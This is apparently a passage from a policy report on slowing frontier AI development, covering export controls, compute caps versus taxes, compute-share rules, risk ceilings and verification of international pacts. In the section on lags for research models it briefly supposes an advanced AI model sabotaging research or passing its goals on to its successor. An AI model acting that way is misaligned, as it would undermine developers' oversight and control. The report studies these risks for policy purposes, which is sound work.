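Scarcity may also have made Chinese developers more efficient. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article for the claim that controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress for this reason. DeepSeek's success is consistent with that view, but developers everywhere have reasons to save compute, and nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited chips. The same paper cites a Center for Strategic and International Studies study of thirty firms that found no harm to innovation from the semiconductor controls. That finding concerns the effect on industry and doesn't show whether the controls slowed China.

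Smuggling and renting chips reduce the effect of export controls by an unknown amount. In a January 2025 discussion published as ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of several American cloud companies. He also said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies. The November 2026 rule targets this renting but is too recent for anyone to know how well it works.

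Controls may make their own effects harder to measure, because they give Chinese companies a reason to hide their computers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that its database covered only 10 to 20 percent of China's total computing performance, based on an outside estimate of that total. A government that relies on such data could easily misjudge its lead, as the United States did in the missile race.

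## Choosing between limits on risk, time and compute

A cap on training compute limits a quantity, while a compute tax sets a price and leaves the quantity to developers. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when each does better. Recent proposals for AI add other things a regulator could limit, such as the danger a company creates or the models it may use for research. The best choice depends largely on how much protection safety research provides.

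### Prices and quantities

If a regulator knew every cost and benefit, a tax and a limit could produce the same result. They differ when the regulator is unsure about costs. A tax fixes how much a developer will spend to avoid using the last unit and lets the quantity vary, while a limit does the reverse.

Suppose a regulator wants a developer to use less compute for research and estimates that the best cut is 10 units. At that point, cutting one more unit would cost the developer 20 and prevent harm of 20. Each further unit costs 2 more than the one before and prevents 3 less harm. But the cost of each unit is equally likely to turn out 1 higher or 1 lower than expected.

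The regulator can set a limit that requires the developer to cut research compute by 10 units, or a tax of 20 on each unit used. If each unit costs 1 more to cut than expected, the best cut is 9.8 units. The developer still cuts 10 under the limit, but under the tax it cuts only 9.5, because cutting another unit would then cost more than 20. The limit therefore misses the best cut by 0.2 and the tax by 0.3, and the misses are the same size if costs are 1 lower than expected. The loss is half the sum of the slopes of marginal cost and marginal benefit (2 and 3) times the square of the miss, which is 0.1 for the limit and 0.225 for the tax.

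Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price is

σ² × (B'' + C'') / (2 × C''²).

Here σ² is the variance of the error about costs, which is 1 in the example. C'' is how much the cost of another unit rises with each unit, or 2, and B'' is how much its benefit changes, or −3. The formula gives

1 × (−3 + 2) / (2 × 4) = −0.125,

which is the difference between the two losses. The negative sign favours the limit. If the benefit fell by only 1 per unit, the result would be +0.125 and the tax would be better.

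A limit is better than a tax when the harm from extra research rises steeply. If a developer would probably lose control of its system beyond some amount of compute, even a small excess would be very harmful, and a tax might not prevent that excess. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. A government that offered a price per flight might get too few, which would be disastrous, or more than it could use.

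A large harm does not by itself favor a limit over a tax. If every unit of research compute did the same harm of 1,000, B'' would be zero and the tax would be better by 0.25. Uncertainty about the harm affects the comparison only if it is related to uncertainty about costs. In AI the two are probably related, because a breakthrough could make research both more profitable and more dangerous. If the developer's costs and the harm prevented both rose by 1 per unit in the example, the best cut would still be 10, so the limit would be exactly right and the tax would miss by 0.5.

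Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, explains why studies of climate change strongly favour a carbon tax over a fixed limit. Emissions over five or ten years are a tiny fraction of the carbon dioxide already in the air, so each further tonne does about the same harm. Danger from AI could be much more concentrated in time. In Gan's main scenario, three quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last 3 of 18 months, so a regulator that misjudged the effect of a tax might have little time to correct it. Weitzman also notes that a price combined with upper and lower limits on the quantity can do better than a price or a fixed limit alone.

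Rules can be more practical when inspectors cannot measure the harm itself. In Weitzman's example, it is hard to measure how much pollution seeps out of an open-pit mine but fairly easy to check that the mine uses the required equipment. AI regulators face a similar choice between limiting the danger and limiting something they can observe.

### Four options and how to inspect them

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, sets out four ways for the American government to slow AI companies. It suggests starting with the simplest and moving towards options that would work better but are harder to run, using only one of the two middle options.

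| Option | Example | What inspectors must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All compute serves outside customers | That no compute trains or improves a model |
| Minimum compute shares | 70% for customers and 25% for safety research | How the company uses its compute, and whether it publishes its safety research |
| Lag on research models | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | What each model is working on, and when its training ended |
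| Maximum risk | Less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company each month | The risk itself, as outside assessors estimate it |

A pause is the easiest limit to enforce, but engineers could meanwhile still find cheaper ways to run models, and a company could stockpile training data for later. The AI Futures Project sees a pause as a stopgap.

Minimum compute shares require inspectors to check that customers are genuine. A company could have an outside firm use its models to produce training data and then buy the data back. It could also train new models on its customers' conversations. The proposal would ban both.

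Inspectors would not have to decide what counts as safety research, because the company would have to publish the results and most of the code. If it used its safety compute for capability research, it would fund all the work but share the benefit with its rivals. However, a company may keep its newest methods out of experiments it has to publish, which could make those experiments less useful for safety. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with about 5 percent of compute for safety, which would do little harm even if all of it advanced capability, and raising the share once the rules work.

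A lag on research models would delay the point at which an advanced model could sabotage research or pass its goals on to its successor. But inspectors would have to judge whether a model's work counts as AI research. This could be difficult if, for example, a model improves software that both researchers and customers use.

A limit on risk is closest to what the regulator cares about. A company could comply by slowing down, withdrawing a model that misbehaves, or choosing a safer but less efficient design. Several outside assessors would have the same access as employees, and the government would take a weighted average of their risk estimates. The AI Futures Project worries that companies would press assessors for low estimates, or that a hostile government would use subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked. It also acknowledges that a limit of 1 percent a month is enormously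 high. American aviation rules allow a 1 in 1 billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

### Fixing the danger or fixing the dates

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan models these options for a developer that obeys the rules, unlike the companies in his racing model. The critical period begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan again assumes that, at full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent probability of disaster.

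A risk ceiling fixes the maximum hazard, but the length of the delay varies because development has to wait until safety research has made the next step safe enough. Fixing the share of compute that goes to capability research sets the dates instead. Development then proceeds at the pace set by that share whether or not the safety research works, so the level of danger can vary.

The next table compares two rules. One is a ceiling of 4.9 percent a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The other sets minimum compute shares of 25 percent for safety research and 7.7 percent for capability research, and leaves the rest for customers. Gan sets both rules so that no level of capability arrives more than 12 months late if safety research is as productive as he assumes. The probability of disaster at full speed is 75 percent in every row.

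| Productivity of safety research | Delay under the ceiling | Disaster under the ceiling | Delay under the shares | Disaster under the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 12 months | 65% | 12 months | 16% |
| Half as high | 25 months | 82% | 12 months | 40% |
| A quarter as high | 52 months | 95% | 12 months | 60% |

The ceiling can increase the total danger because it limits only the monthly hazard. If the industry stayed at the ceiling for 30 months, the hazard would add up to 30 × 0.0492 = 1.48, which implies a 77 percent probability of disaster. In Gan's simulation, development continues at full speed until the hazard reaches the ceiling, and research compute moves to safety only then. Developers that prepared earlier could do much better under the same ceiling. Gan notes that a limit on the total hazard would restrict the probability of disaster directly.

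The comparison also depends on how dangerous he assumes models are to begin with. When safety research is less productive, he assumes less dangerous models so that the full-speed probability stays at 75 percent. If he instead halves the productivity and leaves the danger unchanged, the full-speed probability is 93.5 percent. The ceiling then lowers it to 88.1 percent and causes a delay of about 33 months.

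### Keeping both promises

A regulator might want to promise both a low hazard and a short delay. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Gan therefore adds a deadline that lets no level of capability arrive more than 12 months late, which limits the critical period to 30 months.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month even if the developer stopped advancing. At that rate, disaster would be as likely as not within about a week. To meet the ceiling of 0.0492, safety research has to reduce this hazard by a factor of

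2.82 / 0.0492 ≈ 57,

which takes about 5.8 halvings. If the developer devoted all its compute to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. This fits within the permitted 30.

If safety research is only a times as productive as assumed, the same work takes 17.2 / a months. Both promises are then possible only if

17.2 / a ≤ 30, or a ≥ 0.57.

At half the assumed productivity, the work would take 34 months, and no rule could meet both commitments. Gan proves that this limit holds for every possible order of research and development in his model, although the figure of 0.57 depends on his inputs. That figure is also only a minimum, because it leaves no compute for developing the models.

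### Learn first, then replay

Gan proposes a policy that comes close to this minimum. For the first 12 months, the developer devotes all its compute to safety research and makes no capability progress. It then follows its original development path one year late. Because its compute has quadrupled, capability research needs only 12.5 percent of the total instead of 50 percent, and the remaining 87.5 percent goes to safety.

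This policy satisfies both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. The probability of disaster is 2 percent at the assumed productivity and 8 percent at 0.69 times that level. Gan's results don't show whether another policy could satisfy both promises when productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the assumed level.

Customers receive nothing for 30 months. They lose all the services they would have had in the first two years but only 13 percent of the value over five years, because the developer's compute grows so quickly that most of the value comes after the critical period. If the critical period at full speed lasts 36 months instead of 18, customers wait 48 months and lose 43 percent of the five-year value.

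A regulator could require less if it knew that safety research was at least as productive as assumed. In the version with the smallest loss of value, the developer spends 7.5 months on safety alone, then gives 21 percent of its compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. Customers lose about half of the value over two years and 4.1 percent over five, and the probability of disaster is 8 percent.

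Gan may underestimate these costs by assuming that compute keeps doubling every six months whatever the rule. A company without customers for 30 months would struggle to pay for that many chips. With less compute, it would have to devote a larger share to capability research to keep that research on its original path, leaving less for safety.

### Early months or late ones

The AI Futures Project objects that constant compute shares gain most of their extra time while AI systems are still fairly weak. It would rather gain time later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help with safety research. In Gan's main case, though, early months are worth more, because what researchers learn early protects every later model, whereas a late pause leaves a dangerous model in use while they learn.

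The next table shows the probability of disaster under each rule. At full speed, the probability is 75 percent. Gan adjusts every rule to cause a 12-month delay and starts each pause at the best time.

| Rule | Safety research stays equally productive | Safety research becomes three times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares | 16% | 12% |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 20% | 20% |
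| Pause, with all compute serving customers | 63% | 62% |
| Lag on research models | 68% | 56% |
| Risk ceiling | 65% | 10% |

If stronger models triple the productivity of safety research by the end of the period, the risk ceiling becomes the best rule, as the AI Futures Project expects. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much stronger models will help safety researchers.

Both pauses last a year, but they differ by more than 40 percentage points. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post about a proposed international slowdown, also argues that relevant safety effort matters more than time alone.

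Knowledge from early research might also be less useful for later models. If safety research triples in productivity but half of the early knowledge no longer applies by the end, the best time to begin a year's pause moves from the start of the period to about month nine. Pausing immediately instead raises the probability of disaster only slightly, from 27 to 30 percent. But a late pause cannot undo an earlier breach of the ceiling.

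If safety research provides no protection, the minimum compute shares raise the probability of disaster from 75 to about 80 percent, and the lag raises it to about 92 percent. A year's pause at the start still lowers the probability to about 70 percent, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the developer moves through the most dangerous levels faster afterward. This result assumes that step hazard rises only in proportion to speed. If rapid progress is disproportionately dangerous, the pause could increase the risk, for the same reason as the sudden jump after a compute cap.

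### Who gives up the compute

Compute for safety research has to come from customers or from capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan compares the two when customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received in the critical period, or about two months' worth. If the probability of disaster at full speed is 75 percent, taking the compute from customers and using most of it early lowers it to 51 percent. If the probability at full speed is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Among the rules he tests, also cutting capability research would lower these probabilities by less than one more percentage point.

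Taking compute from customers is better than slowing capability research if customers will receive more than 63.5 percent of all compute after the critical period. Otherwise, slowing research is better. The case for slowing research is also stronger when society is willing to give up more services, because each further unit of compute taken from customers is worth more to them.

Which limit is cheaper also depends on how a company currently uses its compute. If capability research already takes more than 64 percent of it, slowing research is cheaper even if customers could use every chip this freed. The company mentioned earlier may be above that level. It spends at least 73 percent of its compute budget on uses other than serving paying customers, but not all of that is capability research.

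Even a safety share of 15 percent would probably be a large increase. Gan reports that safety accounted for about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years.

A regulator could set fixed shares before it knows how safety research will work. In Gan's tests, this does almost as well as choosing the shares after finding out. The exception is when safety research also advances capability, because the regulator then does not know how many services will be lost under a given share.

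### Measuring protection and danger

Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so Gan infers it, as in his racing model, from the forecasters' judgment that a risk cap would lower the probability of disaster to 40 percent. If they had said 60 percent, his estimate of that productivity would be only about 0.43 times as large, and no rule could meet both the same ceiling and the same deadline.

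A lower estimate of the danger makes the promises easier to keep. If the full-speed probability were 25 percent and the ceiling stayed the same, safety research would have to reduce the final hazard only about 12-fold. A productivity of 0.35 times the assumed level would then be enough.

The hazard is also hard to estimate. *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that capability thresholds are easier to measure than risk thresholds and that companies' safety frameworks use them most often. But a test showing that a model can find flaws in software does not measure the chance that the model will cause a disaster next month.

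A year without a disaster is weak evidence about the level of risk, because it has a probability of 89 percent if the risk is 1 percent a month and 99 percent if it is 0.1 percent. Assessors may therefore disagree widely. If three of them estimate a company's monthly risk at 0.2, 0.5 and 5 percent, the average is 1.9 percent. A 1 percent cap on the average would require the company to slow down, although two of the three assessors think its risk is below 1 percent.

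Compute shares avoid this problem because inspectors can enforce them without estimating the hazard. That is a good reason to begin with them, but the regulator still needs some evidence of danger to decide how large the shares should be. The AI Futures Project suggests adjusting the shares as government tests show how quickly capabilities are advancing.

Both of Gan's papers are preprints from November 2026. He states that he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, and that he checked all the output himself. A reader can verify the calculation behind the 57-fold reduction by hand, but verifying the simulated probabilities requires an independent check of the code.

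Better evidence on how productive safety research is would directly help a regulator, because ruling out low productivity reduces the compute customers have to give up. Researchers could start by applying safety methods developed on one model to a stronger successor and counting the failures the methods still prevent. This would show how well safety knowledge carries over, but not how those failures translate into a probability of disaster.

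## Agreements between states

If one country limits the speed of AI development, foreign developers remain free to race. States can agree to adopt the same limit, but no court can force them to obey it. An agreement lasts only while each state expects to do better by keeping it than by secretly breaking it.

### When cheating pays

Suppose two states agree to pause AI development for T months. A state that secretly carries on gains g a month until its rival notices, which takes D months. Both then race for the rest of the period, and the cheater loses b a month, the amount by which the pact was better for it than a race. Cheating does not pay if

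g × D < b × (T − D).

Suppose the pause lasts 36 months, and a state that cheats gains g = 5 a month until it is detected and loses b = 2 a month for the rest of the pause. If detection takes one month, cheating would gain the state 5 and then lose it 2 × 35 = 70, so it keeps the pact. If detection takes twelve months, cheating would gain it 60 and lose it 2 × 24 = 48, so it cheats. The gain and the loss are equal when detection takes about 10.3 months.

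The pact weakens as its end approaches, because a state that cheats has less to lose. With a year left, the pact holds only if cheating is detected within 3.4 months.

The inequality also assumes that the rival can still respond. Detection after eight months would deter cheating in this example, since the gain of 40 is less than the loss of 56. But if six months were enough to build a decisive lead, the rival would find out too late to impose that loss.

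### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

A leader can also reward a laggard for holding back. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a pact in which the leader shares some of its knowledge and the laggard gives up trying to reach the most powerful form of AI. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they are not making weapons.

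In each period of the model, a state chooses whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that hurts both states. Transformative AI arrives after an unknown number of discoveries, and the first state to reach it gains a lasting advantage. Until then, the states split the benefit of any discovery they both have, while a discovery that only the leader has benefits the leader alone.

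Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard starts researching, the race resumes permanently. While the pact holds, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, the laggard gets knowledge without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents.

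In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, the pact works at only one size of gap.

| Leader's advantage | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Prefers to race | Willing to share | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Accepts the pact | Willing to share | Pact |
| 3 or more | Accepts the pact | Prefers to stop sharing | Race |

A laggard only one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up. A leader that is far ahead has little fear of losing, so it mainly weighs the gain from withholding a discovery against the added risk of accidents. Each discovery is worth 0.9 per period in this example. By withholding one, the leader keeps the half that would have gone to the laggard, or 0.45 per period. The laggard then resumes research, which raises the leader's expected losses from accidents by 0.25 per period. Sharing is worthwhile for the leader only when it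 is in real danger of being overtaken, because losing the race instead of winning it lowers its payoff by 5 per period.

The leader cannot rely on a distant laggard to drop out. With these numbers, a period of research brings the laggard discoveries worth about 3.4 on average and costs it 1.25, including losses from its own accidents, so it keeps researching even with no chance of winning. A wide gap would be enough to prevent a race if discoveries were worth much less, but if they were worth much more, no gap would allow a pact.

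Lower stakes do not necessarily help states reach an agreement. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1 per period, the laggard accepts the pact at every gap, but the leader no longer has enough reason to share at any gap. They found the conditions for this middle range partly by computation and have not proved them for every case.

Paying the laggard instead of sharing knowledge with it can fail because the gap widens with each discovery, until the leader no longer needs to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this races while it still has a chance. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard able to return to the race, so the leader continues to have a reason to keep its promise. Payments can also work in some cases, such as when discoveries come slowly.

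The pact can survive even if one side cannot observe the other. A laggard that can research in secret may still comply if transformative AI is far off, or if accidents are likely, since an accident would reveal its research. A leader that can hide discoveries can promise to share one on fixed dates. That arrangement may collapse through bad luck if the leader goes so long without a discovery that it has nothing left to share. Stafford and Trager model these problems separately, so their results do not cover cases where both states can cheat unseen.

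### What the nuclear bargain shows

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons contains a similar exchange. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and the treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union had first negotiated a simple ban on spreading weapons. As Stafford and Trager recount, other countries objected that this would permanently divide the world into haves and have-nots, and several of them could have built a bomb within a decade. In response, the superpowers added the articles on peaceful technology.

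This history is good evidence that countries close to a dangerous technology can demand something for giving it up, and that rivals can agree to provide it. It is harder to establish whether the exchange prevented many countries from building bombs. About 40 countries can make nuclear weapons and only nine have done so, but many of the others also had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally.

Civilian nuclear help may have spread weapons. Some studies cited by Stafford and Trager find that countries receiving it were more likely to pursue a bomb, although one of them also finds that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made countries less likely to do so. AI knowledge could be at least as hard as nuclear knowledge to divide into safe and dangerous parts.

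The nuclear treaty also let the leading powers keep their weapons while it restrained everyone else. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, argues that arms control generally does not happen when it limits the power of powerful countries. He notes that the bans on chemical and biological weapons were easier to agree on because some powerful countries thought other weapons were more effective. The nuclear treaty is therefore a better precedent for an agreement between two leading AI powers to restrain third countries than for one in which both powers stop.

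### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an agreement backed by trade restrictions. A new International AI Organization would set minimum safety standards and certify countries that enforce them. Member countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell chips to those countries.

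The standards could require each country to license companies that use large amounts of compute, data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and training runs above a threshold such as 10^24 operations. Data centres could not serve unlicensed developers and would have to account for every advanced chip they bought.

The organisation would audit governments to check that each had adopted the rules and could enforce them. National regulators would inspect the companies. This would keep foreign inspectors away from a leading developer's secrets, and the need to protect those secrets is a major obstacle to direct international inspection. A country without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

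Aviation already works much this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines. It cannot ground a plane, but the United States can bar airlines from countries that fall short of the standards. The International Maritime Organization similarly audits countries' oversight of shipping. Foreign ports may detain or turn away ships from a country that fails, and other ships that have called at that country's ports may face costly inspections.

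Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft account for some of that improvement, so the figures do not measure the effect of the audits. Airlines and their governments also share an interest in avoiding crashes, whereas a government that wants its AI developers to win a race has more reason to overlook violations.

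### Whether countries would join

A trade club becomes more attractive as it grows. Suppose a country could sell AI products worth 100 a year if every foreign market were open, and meeting the club's standards would cost it 20. Members and outsiders do not trade AI products with each other. If members make up a share m of the market, the country gets 100 × m − 20 by joining and 100 × (1 − m) by staying out. Joining is better only if members make up more than 60 percent of the market.

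When the club covers 70 percent of the total market, a member earns 50 and an outsider earns 30. If a country with 25 percent of the total market leaves, the remaining members earn 25 each but could earn 55 outside, so they leave too. Trager and colleagues warn that such a cascade could occur if certification depends on a country enforcing the trade restrictions. The same requirement helps a large club survive, because a country cannot keep its certificate while quietly trading with outsiders.

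A new club has the opposite problem. When its members hold 30 percent of the market, a country gets 10 from joining and 70 from staying out, so the first members need another reason to join, which control of chips could provide. If being cut off from the members' chips reduces an outsider's payoff by another 40, the market share at which joining becomes the better choice falls from 60 to 40 percent. The threat of a cutoff does little to persuade a country that makes its own chips, and China has been moving toward making its own under American export controls.

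A smaller group of friendly countries could agree on stricter standards and share information more freely, but it would leave out the rival whose speed worries them most. Trager and colleagues suggest combining minimum standards for the world with stricter ones for the group.

The plan covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that companies do most of the leading work and that military agreements take longer. But a government could avoid the rules by moving a dangerous project into its armed forces, and still keep its certificate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that many domestic AI laws also exempt defence and national security, as the EU AI Act does, and that governments often leave the separate rules for those fields unpublished.

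### Restraint by one country

A pact between the leading powers would have to restrain both countries instead of just one. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, compares restraint by one country with restraint by both in a scenario where the laggard is six months behind the leader. He assumes that the laggard would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. Catching up takes longer than six months because about 81 percent of the laggard's initial progress comes from the leader's ideas, and fewer are left to copy as the gap narrows.

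The probability of disaster is 80 percent if both countries race and 29 percent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months. The monthly risk ceiling from Gan's comparison of domestic rules lowers the danger from the leader's own systems but raises the global probability of disaster to 97 percent. It raises the global probability because it slows the leader mostly in the late, dangerous stage, when the laggard can catch up with less safety knowledge.

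If both countries pause for 24 months, the probability falls to 7 percent. This assumes that the first country to finish the critical period can end the danger from the other, for example with defences that its AI makes possible. If the slower country instead continues to the same level, the probability is 79 percent even with the pause.

### An agreement with a clock

In Gan's model of a joint pause, both countries stop capability research but keep adding chips. The later the laggard starts cheating, the more compute it has and the less time it needs to reach the leader's frozen level, even though the visible gap has not changed. That time falls from 12 months if it starts cheating when the pause begins to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two.

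Gan combines this with a game in which each country compares four outcomes. The pact is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of monitoring, a race is worth 1.0, a successful secret advance is worth 3.2, and waiting while the rival advances is worth 0.6. If inspectors catch a cheater in time, its rival restarts development and the cheater gets the race value of 1.0. With a probability p of being caught in time, complying is at least as good as cheating when

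2.5 ≥ (1 − p) × 3.2 + p × 1.0,

or when p is at least 32 percent. If inspectors make an average of m findings a month and the laggard needs w months to catch up, the probability of catching it in time is 1 − e^(−m × w). Deterrence therefore requires

m ≥ 0.383 / w.

Monitoring that produces m findings a month costs each country 27 × m. The pact is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, so a country will accept at most 1.5 / 27 = 0.056 findings a month. This rate is enough only while the lagging country needs at least 6.9 months to catch up.

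| Month of the pause | Laggard's catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of the pact after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The pact stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, when its value falls below the 1.0 that racing yields. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the limit falls to 10.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost prevents the pact from starting. Gan chose the model's input values for illustration, so these results are not predictions of how long a treaty would last.

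The minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating may not be very reassuring, because a country that did cheat would still succeed 68 percent of the time. To cut that to 10 percent at the start of the pause, inspectors would need to make 0.19 findings a month. That would cost about 5.2, more than three times the 1.5 that each country gains from the pact compared with racing.

### Close rivals and greater danger

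A pact has less time to work when the countries have similar compute. If a laggard six months behind has as much compute as the leader and relies only on its own research, it catches up in 4.4 months, and no pact is worthwhile at the original monitoring cost. If the countries are also equal in capability, the pact can last 12.4 months when a cheater needs the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive lead, but it cannot start when the cheater needs only six.

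The main example treats catching up with the leader's frozen level as decisive. That is a strong assumption, because in Gan's scenario a leader that restarted after 36 months would still finish the critical period first. The clock would matter as much as it does here only if a temporary lead were useful in itself, perhaps for a military or cyber operation.

A higher risk of disaster doesn't always make the pact stronger. The game assumes a 40 percent risk in a race, lower than the 80 percent in Gan's scenario. At 80 percent, the leader would rather let the laggard cheat than restart a race that would probably kill everyone, so the laggard has no reason to fear detection. Safety research during the pause makes the leader's threat to restart the race believable after 6.1 months, and rising monitoring costs end the pact at 10.4 months. If the risk is only 28 percent, the threat is believable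 from the start, but the benefit of avoiding the race is so small that the pact fails almost at once.

The countries can extend the pact's limit from 18.9 to 25.5 months by agreeing to do equal amounts of safety research, which makes the pact more valuable and cheating less tempting. They could also agree to stop adding chips. In the model, the pact approaches its limit only because research capacity keeps growing, and a freeze on compute would stop that growth. The freeze would hurt customers and safety research, and inspectors would have to check that countries complied.

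### What inspectors can check

Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, illustrates how much inspection a pact might need. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, then pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. Each country would declare its compute and make its research transparent. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would be allowed only in audited clusters. The pause would last about three times as long as the pact in Gan's main example, so it would need much cheaper monitoring, a slower clock or larger benefits.

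Regulators still cannot independently confirm the compute figures that developers report. Trager and colleagues suggest a register of AI chips with a unique number for each. Registering new chips would be easier than finding those already sold, and inspectors could not tell from the register alone whether a chip is being used to serve customers or to train a model.

Inspectors would also have to work quickly. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of nuclear verification that distinguished between collecting information, judging whether a breach mattered and having a countermeasure ready in time. His model includes the cost of monitoring but not the secrets that inspectors might learn. A country might refuse even free inspections to protect those secrets.

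### Deterrence by sabotage

States might be able to deter each other without a pact. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025 that a state could threaten to sabotage a rival's AI projects if the rival tried to gain a dominant lead.

The same threat could make a pact last longer. Suppose sabotage would leave a cheater in Gan's game with a payoff of 0.2 instead of the 1.0 it gets from a race. The probability of being caught in time then needs to be only 0.7 / 3.0, or 23 percent, and a pact is worthwhile as long as the laggard needs at least 4.8 months to catch up. This pact would still hold after two years, when the original pact has failed.

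The threat works only if the other side believes it. A state that discovers cheating gets 0.6 by waiting, so it will not attack if it expects retaliation or war to leave it with less than that. Sabotage may also fail. Destroying a data centre does not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere, and a state that fears an attack has reason to hide or scatter its computers, which makes them harder to inspect.

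False alarms would also be more dangerous under a threat of sabotage. Gan assumes that inspectors' findings are always true. If inspectors had a 1 percent chance of wrongly accusing a country each month, there would be a 30 percent chance of at least one false accusation in three years. A false accusation could restart the race under an ordinary pact, but under a threat of sabotage it could lead to an attack on a country that had kept its word.

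### From talks to terms

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026. Earlier talks on new technologies have moved at different speeds. In 1944, 52 governments took about a month to negotiate the convention that created the International Civil Aviation Organization. Trager describes eight years of UN discussions on autonomous weapons that ended in December 2021 with little more than an agreement to meet for another ten days.

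Negotiators trying to turn a dialogue into a pact that both sides would keep would have to agree on what counts as a breach, what inspectors may see, how soon each side may respond and how to divide the gains. In Gan's example, each country expects half of the control that winning a race would bring. If the leader expects 55 percent instead, the laggard gains less from the pact and has more reason to cheat, and the limit falls from 18.9 to 10.8 months. The leader could offset this by offering the laggard something more, such as the shared knowledge in Stafford and Trager's model, as long as it did not help the laggard catch up.
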